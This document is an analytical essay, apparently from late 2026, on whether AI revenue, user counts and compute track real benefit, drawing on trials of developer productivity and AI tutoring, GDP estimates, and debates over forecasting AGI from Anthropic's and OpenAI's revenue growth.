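OpenAI has about thirty times as many users as Anthropic, but Anthropic has 60% more revenue and almost fifty times as much revenue per user. The comparison is rough because one Anthropic customer can be a bank with thousands of employees, a twelve-month count includes people who have since left, and the two companies book partner sales differently. But Anthropic would need 1.9 billion users for its revenue per user to fall to OpenAI's level, so better data wouldn't change which company ranks first on that measure.

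The rankings differ because revenue depends on more than the number of users:

revenue = users × share who pay × average payment

OpenAI's annual revenue is roughly 1.2 billion users × 1/12 who subscribe × $500 per subscriber. The $500 overstates what a subscriber pays in a year because it also includes revenue from advertising and developers. Eleven in twelve users pay no subscription, which lowers the average revenue per user.

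A very small number of customers raise Anthropic's average spending per customer. The 11,900 or so that spent at least $100,000 over twelve months averaged $2.2 million each. The 40 million others averaged about $230, or $19 a month, which is close to the price of a basic subscription. Coding accounts for much of the difference. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average under $75 a month.

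High revenue per user is decent evidence that a model can do difficult work, since a company is unlikely to pay millions for help with simple tasks. It isn't evidence that Anthropic creates more value than OpenAI, because revenue per user leaves out the value free users get.

### Why user counts level off

A user count can't exceed the number of people. About 6 billion people are online, so ChatGPT's user count could grow fivefold at most unless more people get internet access. Its weekly users rose by a third between late February and early December 2026. At that rate it would reach everyone online in a little over four years, but growth will slow well before then because some people don't want to use it and OpenAI doesn't operate everywhere.

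Revenue has no such limit, because an existing customer can always spend more. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Much of the rise evidently came from existing customers, given how much their spending has grown.

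Capability can keep rising while the number of users stays flat. Someone who used ChatGPT to tidy up emails in 2023 and uses it to run a dozen coding agents in 2026 counts as one weekly user in both years. A forecaster who watched only the user count would think the technology was close to maturity and miss most of what had changed. A cheaper plan or a launch in new countries can also raise the count without any gain in capability. User counts are probably less useful than revenue or compute use for estimating the distance to AGI.

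### Who revenue leaves out

User counts show who AI reaches much better than revenue does. A farmer in Malawi who uses the free version of ChatGPT every day may bring OpenAI no revenue, and may even lose the company money because it pays for the computing. The farmer still counts as one user, just as a New York lawyer does.

User data show trends that would barely appear in revenue, including fast growth in poorer countries. Relative to July 2023, ChatGPT's weekly users have grown fastest in Africa, Asia and countries that score low on the UN's Human Development Index. According to dig.watch, the OpenAI–NBER study found that adoption had grown more than four times as fast in low- and middle-income countries as in rich ones. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, and people with typically female names account for most of its use.

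Relative growth looks larger in places that started near zero, though. A country that goes from 100,000 users to 1 million has grown tenfold, while one that goes from 50 million to 100 million has only doubled but has added about 55 times as many users. OpenAI publishes these regional trends as growth relative to a baseline and ranks countries by messages per person, so the figures show that the gap is narrowing in relative terms but not how many people are still left out.

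A count of free users also includes both people who can't afford to pay and people who don't think the product is worth paying for. A poor student who depends on a free chatbot may gain a great deal from it, while a wealthy person who opens it once a week out of curiosity probably doesn't.

### Does more use mean more benefit?

AI companionship is a reasonable place to test whether continued use of AI shows that it benefits people, because the intended benefit is clear. If companions worked as advertised, their users might be less lonely.

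The Gallup study found the opposite association. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. But Gault reports that Gallup's researchers warn the results can't show whether AI companionship affects people's social lives, whether lonely people turn to AI, or whether something else explains both. Users of a companion app could be lonelier than average even if the app makes them less lonely, just as people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't.

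Other circumstances clearly matter. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, and they felt lonely less often than the rest. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports that safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships were more strongly linked to wellbeing than online habits were. If young people with unsafe homes are both lonelier and more likely to confide in a chatbot, loneliness and confiding in chatbots will be correlated even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

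An experiment can separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also saw more people in person, and some of them said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI.

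This result is harder to dismiss than the Gallup correlation, and more surprising, because more than 84% of these people used AI most often for productivity rather than for company. The amount of daily use didn't predict the effect, although people with older accounts became less lonely than newer users did.

The benefit lasted at least two weeks after people could use AI again, but the evidence for that is weaker. Only 442 of the 625 answered the follow-up survey, and the group that had given up AI for one day lost a larger share of its members (34%, against 24%). If the people who dropped out differed in how lonely they were, the comparison could be biased.

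The experiment also doesn't show that people are worse off with AI overall. Giving it up had no significant effect on participants' mood or general wellbeing. The hours they worked didn't change either, but the researchers didn't measure how much they got done in those hours, which a productivity tool would be expected to improve. Everyone in the study had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample excluded anyone who wanted more, and those may well be the people AI helps most.

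## Checking the proxies against measured benefit

The ChatGPT experiment measured loneliness, and other trials have measured AI's effect on learning and on work, mostly that of software developers. Unlike revenue, compute and user counts, a good trial compares similar people with and without the AI and measures something people want for its own sake, such as working software or what a student can do in an exam.

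### Trials with software developers

The best-known trial, now mostly of historical interest, is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut completion time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI actually increased completion time by 19%.

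The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the AI of late 2026. The more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect the developers believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect. That gap weakens the case for treating revenue as a minimum estimate of value, because these developers couldn't judge even roughly how much the product helped or hurt them.

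METR, which ran the first trial, began a second in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% (a speed-up of about 1.2 times) for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and by 4% (about 1.04 times) for the 47 new ones. The margin of error on each estimate includes no effect.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens eight of them to 9.5 hours each and the other two to one hour each, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%.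 If the developer holds back the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving is only 5%. For this reason, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project treats the 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

### What staff surveys add

People report much larger productivity gains in surveys than the trials measured. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its technical staff put their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI. The survey was a Slack poll of 130 people, according to METR. Mythos was a much better model than any used in the trials, so part of the difference from 1.2 is probably real. But part may be overestimation, since the developers in the first trial also wrongly thought AI had made them faster.

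Some of the rest comes from confusing speed with value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about each separately in early 2026. The median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold gain in speed. But if the dashboard is only as useful as an ordinary hour's work, the researcher has gained no value, and nobody would have built it without AI. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates of the time engineers save with OpenAI's Codex.

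Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Ryan Greenblatt proposes a stricter definition of productivity gains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Under this definition, AI makes staff four times as productive if Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and staff who got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the multiplier at Anthropic is about 1.55.

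Thomas Kwa of METR worked from code instead of opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

gain in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent coding. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, which is doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the gain falls to about 2.1. Kwa settles on a gain of roughly 2.5 and acknowledges that researchers may be writing some barely useful code because coding has become fun.

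Anthropic estimates that Mythos speeds up its overall progress less than twofold, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It also checked early reports that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or less independent than they had seemed. So the fourfold figure is best read as a measure of how helpful staff found the model, and it seems more likely that they get around 1.5 to 2.5 times as much useful work done.

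### From more code to more software

Even a correct figure for coding can exaggerate the benefit to people who use software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), three economists studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

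| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = without them) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Writing the code at the top of the table uses compute and tokens, but the public gets only what developers release. The amount of code increased seventeenfold, while the number of releases rose 30%.

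The economists then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

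The gains shrink because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and launch the product:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time AI doesn't help with + share it does ÷ speed-up on that share)

If AI makes coding four times as fast and coding is half of the job, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4), or 1.6. Even if coding took no time, the job would only go twice as fast. The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of the tasks that have become faster. Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages. Kwa doubts that the bottleneck is as severe inside Anthropic, because its researchers would then now be spending less than a fifth of their time on code.

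A better model doesn't necessarily lead to more finished work either. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had stayed on Opus. With Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The developers also didn't slow down during the ban, when each opened about 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out.

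The title is a bit strong for this evidence. Over 90% of the pull requests were being merged anyway, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample of 2,019, developers had merged 95% themselves. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when the ban began. A better model might let people attempt harder work or spend less time fixing mistakes, and counting pull requests would miss both. Still, losing the best model for almost three weeks had no visible effect on how much code these developers finished.

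### Other occupations

The evidence outside software is older and a little more encouraging. Demirer and colleagues cite a review in which most estimates of AI's effect on particular tasks fell between 15% and 50%. The research covers customer support, law, consulting and writing, but much of it tested early chatbots. But the same paper also cites Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while the average quality of new books fell.

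Teaching is a clear case of a user gaining at someone else's expense. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching, which found that AI can undermine learning. Students felt less motivated and found the AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. But a teacher who saves an hour a week has good reason to keep using the product, and a school has good reason to keep paying for it, so the product would look successful by both revenue and user counts.

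Company-wide results are harder to interpret because most of them come from surveys. In a survey of almost 50,000 workers by the consultancy PwC, cited by Platformer, 92% of those who used AI daily said they were more productive than their peers. PwC also surveyed 4,454 chief executives, and only 12% said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, while 56% were getting no benefit from it, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting*.

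Both surveys could be accurate. Daily users are the people AI suits best, and most companies employ many others who rarely use it. Someone who finishes a report an hour early may spend that hour on work that earns the company nothing. The 12% counts only executives who reported two improvements at once, so about a third of the executives presumably saw one or the other.

### Four tests of AI in education

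Education is a good place to compare usage with benefit, because exams measure the result directly. Four recent studies of AI in education found very different effects. They measured them in standard deviations (SD), and a gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th:

| Where | How students used the AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,763 pupils | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned and led | +0.26 SD in maths |
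| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | Alone, as an optional chat beside online exercises | +0.06 to 0.08 SD in maths |
| A US university, 2,379 students | As an addition to existing courses | −0.37 SD in grades, among sections of the same course |
| 19 universities | In whatever way the instructor designed | +0.32 SD in exams |

In a trial in Sierra Leone, a randomly chosen half of the maths classrooms used Google's Gemini for about half of their lessons over eight weeks. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that 69% of the pupils in those classrooms reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for. Google has an interest in the result, but an outside company wrote and administered the tests. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The trial tested a whole way of teaching, including partner work and class discussion, so the effect can't be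 attributed to the software alone. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's exercises together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, over two school years in Tennessee. A user count would have looked very good, since 96% of the students tried the tutor. But the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were a word or two long, or clicks on a suggested prompt. The gains were about the same as Khan Academy produces without AI, so the exercises may well account for all of them. Many students in the comparison group were using other maths software, which makes this a tougher test than the one in Sierra Leone.

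The programme was still good value at about $15 per student per year. Human tutoring has a much larger effect, around 0.3 SD, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student. A school district could therefore learn almost nothing from revenue about which of the two is the better use of its money.

The university result is the most worrying. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that access to a tutor lowered students' grades, and lowered their participation on the university's online course platform by 0.90 SD. The tutor may have replaced studying that worked better. However, only 30 instructors took part, and the 0.29 SD fall in grades across all courses was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Grades may also have fallen by more than students' knowledge did, because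 grades can depend partly on participation.

AI can help undergraduates learn, not only schoolchildren. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a clear gain in learning, measured mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams in which students couldn't use AI. The design of the course and the tutor seems to matter more than whether students are at school or university. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems, then did worse in an exam without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm.

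Tracking how deeply students used the tutor would have exposed the problem in Tennessee, but not the one with unrestricted GPT-4, because a student who gets a chatbot to do all the homework is a heavy user. A company that tracked only logins and messages could easily have judged the harmful version to be the better product.

### AI revenue is not its contribution to GDP

If AI makes enough people more productive, the gain should eventually show up in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Dividing AI revenue by GDP is the wrong way to estimate AI's contribution, for several reasons.

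Companies buy much of the AI that is sold, but GDP counts only final sales. Suppose households pay a law firm $1,000 for wills, and the firm pays $100 of that to an American AI company. If the firm used to spend the same $100 on a typing service, AI revenue has risen by $100 and GDP hasn't changed. But if AI lets the firm write twice as many wills for the same $1,000, inflation-adjusted GDP rises by far more than the AI company earned.

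Imports don't count as domestic production. If an American company builds a $10 billion data centre and spends $7 billion of that on imported chips, American GDP rises by $3 billion. A German firm's Claude subscription is an American export, so it adds to American GDP.

GDP also excludes consumer surplus, so it misses most of the value people get from free products. Free AI can even lower GDP. Someone who asks ChatGPT a tax question instead of paying an accountant $200 is better off by up to $200, while measured GDP falls by $200.

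The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The construction boom is set to be among the country's largest in peacetime, but most of the money is spent on imports. Adding the effects of the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%.

Furman's 0.3% is a bit under $100 billion a year in an economy of a little over $30 trillion. It is close to the $105 billion combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August only by coincidence, since it measures construction in one country and the run rate measures worldwide sales. The construction would have raised GDP just as much if nobody had ever used the finished data centres, so it isn't evidence that AI is useful.

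Evidence that AI is useful would have to come from productivity, meaning output per hour of work. Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain from AI "debatable and not large". That falls well short of the fourfold gain reported in a staff survey, but it fits quite well with the small rise in software releases.

A real gain could also still be too small to see. Suppose AI makes a tenth of all working hours 20% more productive. Total output rises by 2%, and if that takes four years, productivity growth goes up by half a percentage point a year. Growth often varies by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI. The economist Robert Solow noted in 1987 that heavy spending on computers had yet to show up in the productivity statistics, so a delay wouldn't be unusual, though it wouldn't be evidence that a large gain is coming.

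### Counting completed work

A company doesn't have to wait for the national statistics. It can use Friar's "useful intelligence per dollar", which OpenAI published in July 2026. Besides the cost of each success, the scorecard covers whether the work matters, how dependable the results are and whether each dollar buys more work as use grows. The cost has a formula:

cost per successful task = full cost of the work ÷ number of results that met the standard

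Suppose a law firm has 1,000 contracts to review and tries two models. Staff check every result, at a cost of $5 each. All the numbers are invented:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 100 million | 80 million |
| Paid for the model | $200 | $2,000 |
| Paid for staff to check | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Reviews that met the standard | 600 | 900 |
| Cost per successful review | $8.67 | $7.78 |
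| Cost per success if a check costs 10 cents | $0.50 | $2.33 |

The cheap model used more tokens and did less useful work, so the firm would misjudge the models if it compared their token counts. It would also misjudge them if it compared their prices, because most of the cost is staff time, and the expensive model wastes less of it. This is Friar's main argument, and it's a good one.

The last row shows when the argument fails. If checking is nearly free, as it can be when software runs automatic tests, the firm should buy the cheap model and accept more failures. Axios reports that some buyers are experimenting with software that picks the best-value model for each task. OpenAI charges more than most, so it presumably has a commercial interest in buyers focusing on the second-last row instead.

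Friar's example also falls short of her formula. She cites a set of long engineering tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% while Claude Fable 5 scored 69.9%, at an estimated 36% lower cost. Her formula calls for real work and includes the cost of the people who check it, but these are benchmark results, and the cost covers only the price of using the models.

The formula omits three things even when a company applies it properly. It doesn't include the value of a success, and a $7.78 review is a bad deal if it's worth only $5 to the firm. It leaves out what the same work would cost without AI. It also doesn't count the harm from errors that the checker misses. If ten of the 900 approved contracts each contain a mistake that costs a client $1,000, the harm is $10,000, which is more than the firm spent on the whole project.

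Anthropic estimated the value of work completed in Claude Code, its coding tool, by comparing tasks with freelance job postings. The estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. But many users would never have paid a freelancer to do the work, so the estimate is probably too high for the same reason that estimates of time saved are.

### Figures to report together

A company, or a government that wants to know whether AI is helping, would do best to collect these figures for the same product over the same period:

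1. Revenue for a named month, and the price of a fixed piece of work.
2. The compute that served customers, separately from the compute for research.
3. Active users, and how many of them use the product daily.
4. Tasks that met the buyer's standard, and the full cost of each.
5. A final outcome, such as exam results or software that people use, compared with similar people who didn't have the AI.
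6. Costs to anyone other than the buyer.

The fifth is the most expensive to collect and the most informative. When the figures disagree, the pattern helps to narrow down the cause:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rises, successful tasks don't | Higher prices, waste, or agents that use more tokens per job | Spending per successful task |
| Revenue is flat, successful tasks rise | Prices are falling and buyers keep more of the value | The price of a fixed piece of work |
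| Compute rises, revenue and tasks don't | More research, or chips waiting for customers | How the developer divides its compute |
| Users rise, outcomes don't | People try the product but hardly use it, as in Tennessee | Use per person |
| Successful tasks rise, final output doesn't | A bottleneck further on, or tasks that weren't worth doing | Where finished work is waiting |
| Use rises, outcomes get worse | The AI is replacing something that worked better | A trial that takes the AI away from some users |
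| The buyer gains, other people lose | The price leaves out a cost, as it may for teachers' students | Outcomes for the people affected |

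## Estimating the distance to AGI from revenue

A forecast of AGI from revenue needs two numbers: how fast revenue will grow, and how much an AI company will be earning when AGI arrives. In early 2026 Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027* (a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027), combined the two in a very short argument:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate.
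2. The leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
3. So AGI will arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion on this trend, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

Larsen used "AGI" to mean AI whose removal would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers would. This standard is much narrower than outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

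Larsen set the lower limit at $100 billion because AGI in 2026 seemed unlikely. The upper limit is about a tenth of the world economy. Larsen reasoned that if one company earned that much, the whole AI industry would probably be earning more than half of today's world economic output, and AI that valuable would surely be AGI. Larsen trusted this second premise more than the first. Larsen also thought growth would probably slow at some point.

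The first premise was accurate about the past. Anthropic's recognised revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. The run rate then grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, slightly ahead of Larsen's trend.

The argument is appealing because its second premise can be very vague without affecting the estimate much, provided that rapid growth continues. The top of Larsen's range is a hundred times the bottom, but at tenfold annual growth a company gets from the bottom to the top in two years. At threefold growth it takes just over four years, and at 25% a year, which is typical of a large, mature technology company, it takes almost 21.

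The two premises also refer to different companies. The first uses the growth of Anthropic, which was catching up, while the second is about the leading AI company, which was OpenAI until 2026. The leader's run rate tripled in 2024, from $2 billion to $6 billion, and grew a little over threefold in 2025. It then rose from OpenAI's $20 billion to Anthropic's $81 billion in ten months, a pace of about 5.4-fold a year, which is still well short of tenfold.

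### Is the argument circular?

One critic compared Anthropic to a puppy that has doubled in size over the past few weeks. If the trend continues, the puppy will outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books. Only a mutant could grow that large, so by this reasoning the puppy must be a mutant. Similarly, if only AGI could earn a company $10 trillion a year, anyone who predicts that revenue has already predicted AGI.

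Larsen's defenders replied that people have watched many puppies grow up, and they all stop growing. Nobody has watched AI mature, they said, and there's reason to think it could go much further, because people do all the work in the economy and AI could in principle do anything people can. The critic accepted this but still objected that the revenue trend isn't separate evidence for AGI.

The critic is right about revenue that hasn't arrived yet. If $10 trillion in revenue requires AGI, then reaching it by 2028 can't be more likely than reaching AGI by 2028. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by then should give the revenue at most a 10% chance, and extending the trend line gives them no reason to change their mind.

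Revenue that has already come in, by contrast, can favour one view over another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sceptic thinks there's a 20% chance that AGI is close. The sceptic gives revenue a 60% chance of growing sixfold next year if AGI is close, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If revenue does grow sixfold, the sceptic should raise the probability that AGI is close from 20% to 43%. So Larsen's argument works better as a reason to keep watching revenue than as a forecast.

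### Growth usually slows

Another objection is that fast-growing companies nearly always slow down as they get bigger. When OpenAI projected in 2025 that its revenue would reach $100 billion in 2028, Epoch AI looked for precedents and found seven American companies in fifty years that had gone from about $10 billion of annual revenue to $100 billion in under a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and the median growth rate during these climbs was about 30% a year. Outside the United States, ByteDance took five years.

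Epoch also looked for companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion. Nvidia did it twice. Gilead Sciences did it because of a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy because of a spike in gas prices, but both companies' revenue levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

Anthropic has already broken this pattern. A fair comparison has to use recognised revenue, since the historical figures are for whole years. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches October's run rate, Anthropic will recognise about $53.5 billion in 2026, up from $4.6 billion in 2025. Modest further growth would then take its 2027 revenue past $100 billion.

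Larsen's critics found companies that briefly grew at a similar pace. Zoom's revenue doubled every quarter for a while during the pandemic, and Moderna's grew 2.5-fold in a single quarter. But the pandemic caused both surges, and both ended abruptly. Anthropic grew without such a shock, by improving its products, which a company can in principle keep doing.

History is therefore a weak guide here, though it still favours some slowdown. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out that no company's revenue has ever grown to rival the world economy. A forecaster who relied only on past companies would conclude from this that AGI will never come.

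### Compute grows more slowly than revenue

A company's revenue is its compute multiplied by what it earns from each unit of compute. Compute can't grow tenfold a year, and Anthropic's compute roughly tripled in 2026. In the past, a lab could make up some of the gap between revenue growth and compute growth by moving chips from research to serving customers, but it can't do this indefinitely. After that, its revenue can grow faster than its compute only if it earns more from every chip.

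Anthropic did exactly that in the first ten months of 2026, when its revenue per gigawatt rose at least 2.5-fold. Two more years of Larsen's trend would require much larger increases. Assume that Anthropic had 5 gigawatts in October and that its compute triples each year:

| Date | Compute | Revenue at tenfold growth | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 5 GW | $81 billion | $16 billion |
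| October 2027 | 15 GW | $810 billion | $54 billion |
| October 2028 | 45 GW | $8.1 trillion | $180 billion |

With Nvidia's GB200 chips, $180 billion per gigawatt comes to about $150,000 a year per H100-equivalent, which is a professional's salary. That average includes chips used for research, which bring in no revenue. Customers might pay that much if each chip did a professional's job, but not for a somewhat better coding assistant. The last row of the table therefore more or less requires AGI, which is also the critic's point about the puppy.

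Price competition makes it harder to estimate the distance to AGI from revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending on AI. The average price of a million tokens fell by 41% between March and late summer 2026, from about $1.15 to $0.68, so customers had to buy 1.7 times as many tokens to keep revenue level. Better chips and software let each chip produce more tokens, so a lab's revenue per chip can rise while token prices fall. But Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian expects the price war to reduce what labs earn from tokens.

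### New abilities or wider adoption

Combining OpenAI and Anthropic removes most of the effect of one overtaking the other. You and Bye did this in August 2026 and found that growth had sped up two years in a row. The last row below adds Anthropic's October figure and OpenAI's autumn run rate of about $50 billion:

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth, as a yearly pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
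| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5-fold |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to about $131 billion | Very roughly threefold |

You and Bye had already noticed that growth might be slowing within 2026. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again. The last row also suggests a slowdown, though it covers only a couple of months and the exact dates of the figures are uncertain.

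Whether growth recovers depends partly on what caused it. Revenue can grow through progress, as models become able to do more things that people will pay for, or through diffusion, as more people use what models can already do. Diffusion alone can produce fast growth for a while. Suppose a model never improves, and 10% of the offices it suits use it in the first year, 40% in the second and 80% in the third. Its revenue rises eightfold in two years and then almost stops growing.

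Both causes probably contributed in 2026. You and Bye compare the coding agents of late 2025 with ChatGPT, which had crossed a similar threshold of usefulness three years earlier. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, reached an annualised $1 billion in 2023, and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. Revenue growth from coding agents could slow in the same way. If agents cross further thresholds, such as taking on large projects or doing office work outside software, each may start a new wave of adoption, and total revenue could keep growing fast even as growth from each wave slows.

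Ramp's data suggest that the next wave hadn't started by September. The share of American businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%. Kharazian told Nolan that, outside coding, the labs still hadn't built a product that makes most white-collar workers meaningfully more productive. This is one company's data, August is a slow month, and firms that already pay can spend more without raising the share. Even so, Anthropic seems unlikely to reach $10 trillion by selling mainly to programmers.

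According to You and Bye, combined revenue would match today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling every year. They call this a very naive calculation, and use it only to show that growth must either slow within six years or transform the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, had earlier extrapolated AI revenue in a similar way and got a date in the early 2030s.

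### Large revenue without AGI

AGI would almost certainly bring in a lot of revenue if its owner chose to sell it, but it is less certain that high revenue would mean a company has AGI. Kokotajlo believes it would, on the grounds that a company earning $10 trillion would need its AI to work in nearly every industry. If the AI lacked some important human skill, it couldn't do the jobs that need that skill, and the company would earn less.

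But the world already spends about $10 trillion on engineering, medical advice, legal work and similar services. An AI that excelled at these could earn a huge amount while being unable to write a good joke or wire a house. Another critic argued that systems only slightly better than those of early 2026 could also earn trillions after spreading through the economy for a decade.

Kokotajlo agreed, and proposed limiting the argument to about the next two years. A lab that reaches $10 trillion by 2029 can't have done so with slightly improved versions of current models, because there wouldn't be time to build products around them and reorganise every industry. A direct replacement for human professionals could spread that fast because employers wouldn't have to reorganise much.

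The amended argument is an improvement, and it means forecasters should consider when revenue reaches $10 trillion, not only whether it does. Reaching that level in 2029 would be strong evidence of AGI, but reaching it in 2040 would be much weaker evidence. The amended argument is also of very little use for predicting what happens if growth slows to threefold, because revenue then wouldn't reach $10 trillion until 2031.

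The low end of Larsen's range has a different problem. Anthropic will probably pass $100 billion within weeks or months, but $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world economy, and Walmart earns about seven times as much. Epoch AI's rough estimate of what OpenAI could earn from the AI of 2025 and its near-term successors was already higher. It assumed that AI makes remote-compatible work 10% more productive, that such work is a fifth of a $110 trillion world economy, and that OpenAI keeps a tenth of the gain:

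$110 trillion × 20% × 10% × 10% = $220 billion a year

All three percentages are guesses, but none of them requires anything close to AGI. You and Bye think that if combined revenue passes $300 billion in 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models never improve again. Revenue of $100 billion is therefore poor evidence of AGI, and $1 trillion is decent evidence only if AI companies reach it soon.

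### How the growth rate changes the date

Starting from Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion on 31 October 2026, the time to reach a given revenue is:

years = log(target ÷ 81 billion) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| Yearly growth | Time to $1 trillion | Time to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold (Larsen's trend) | 1.1 years (December 2027) | 2.1 years (December 2028) |
| Sixfold | 1.4 years (March 2028) | 2.7 years (July 2029) |
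| Threefold | 2.3 years (February 2029) | 4.4 years (March 2031) |
| 2.4-fold (July to October 2026) | 2.9 years (September 2029) | 5.5 years (spring 2032) |
| Threefold, then twofold, then 50%, then 25% a year | 4.4 years (spring 2031) | 14.7 years (mid-2041) |

The 2.4-fold annual rate comes from the run rate's rise from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. The run rate grew at an annual pace of only 1.7-fold over August and September, then 4.9-fold in October. Three months of growth is weak evidence, particularly when one large customer can change the run rate by billions.

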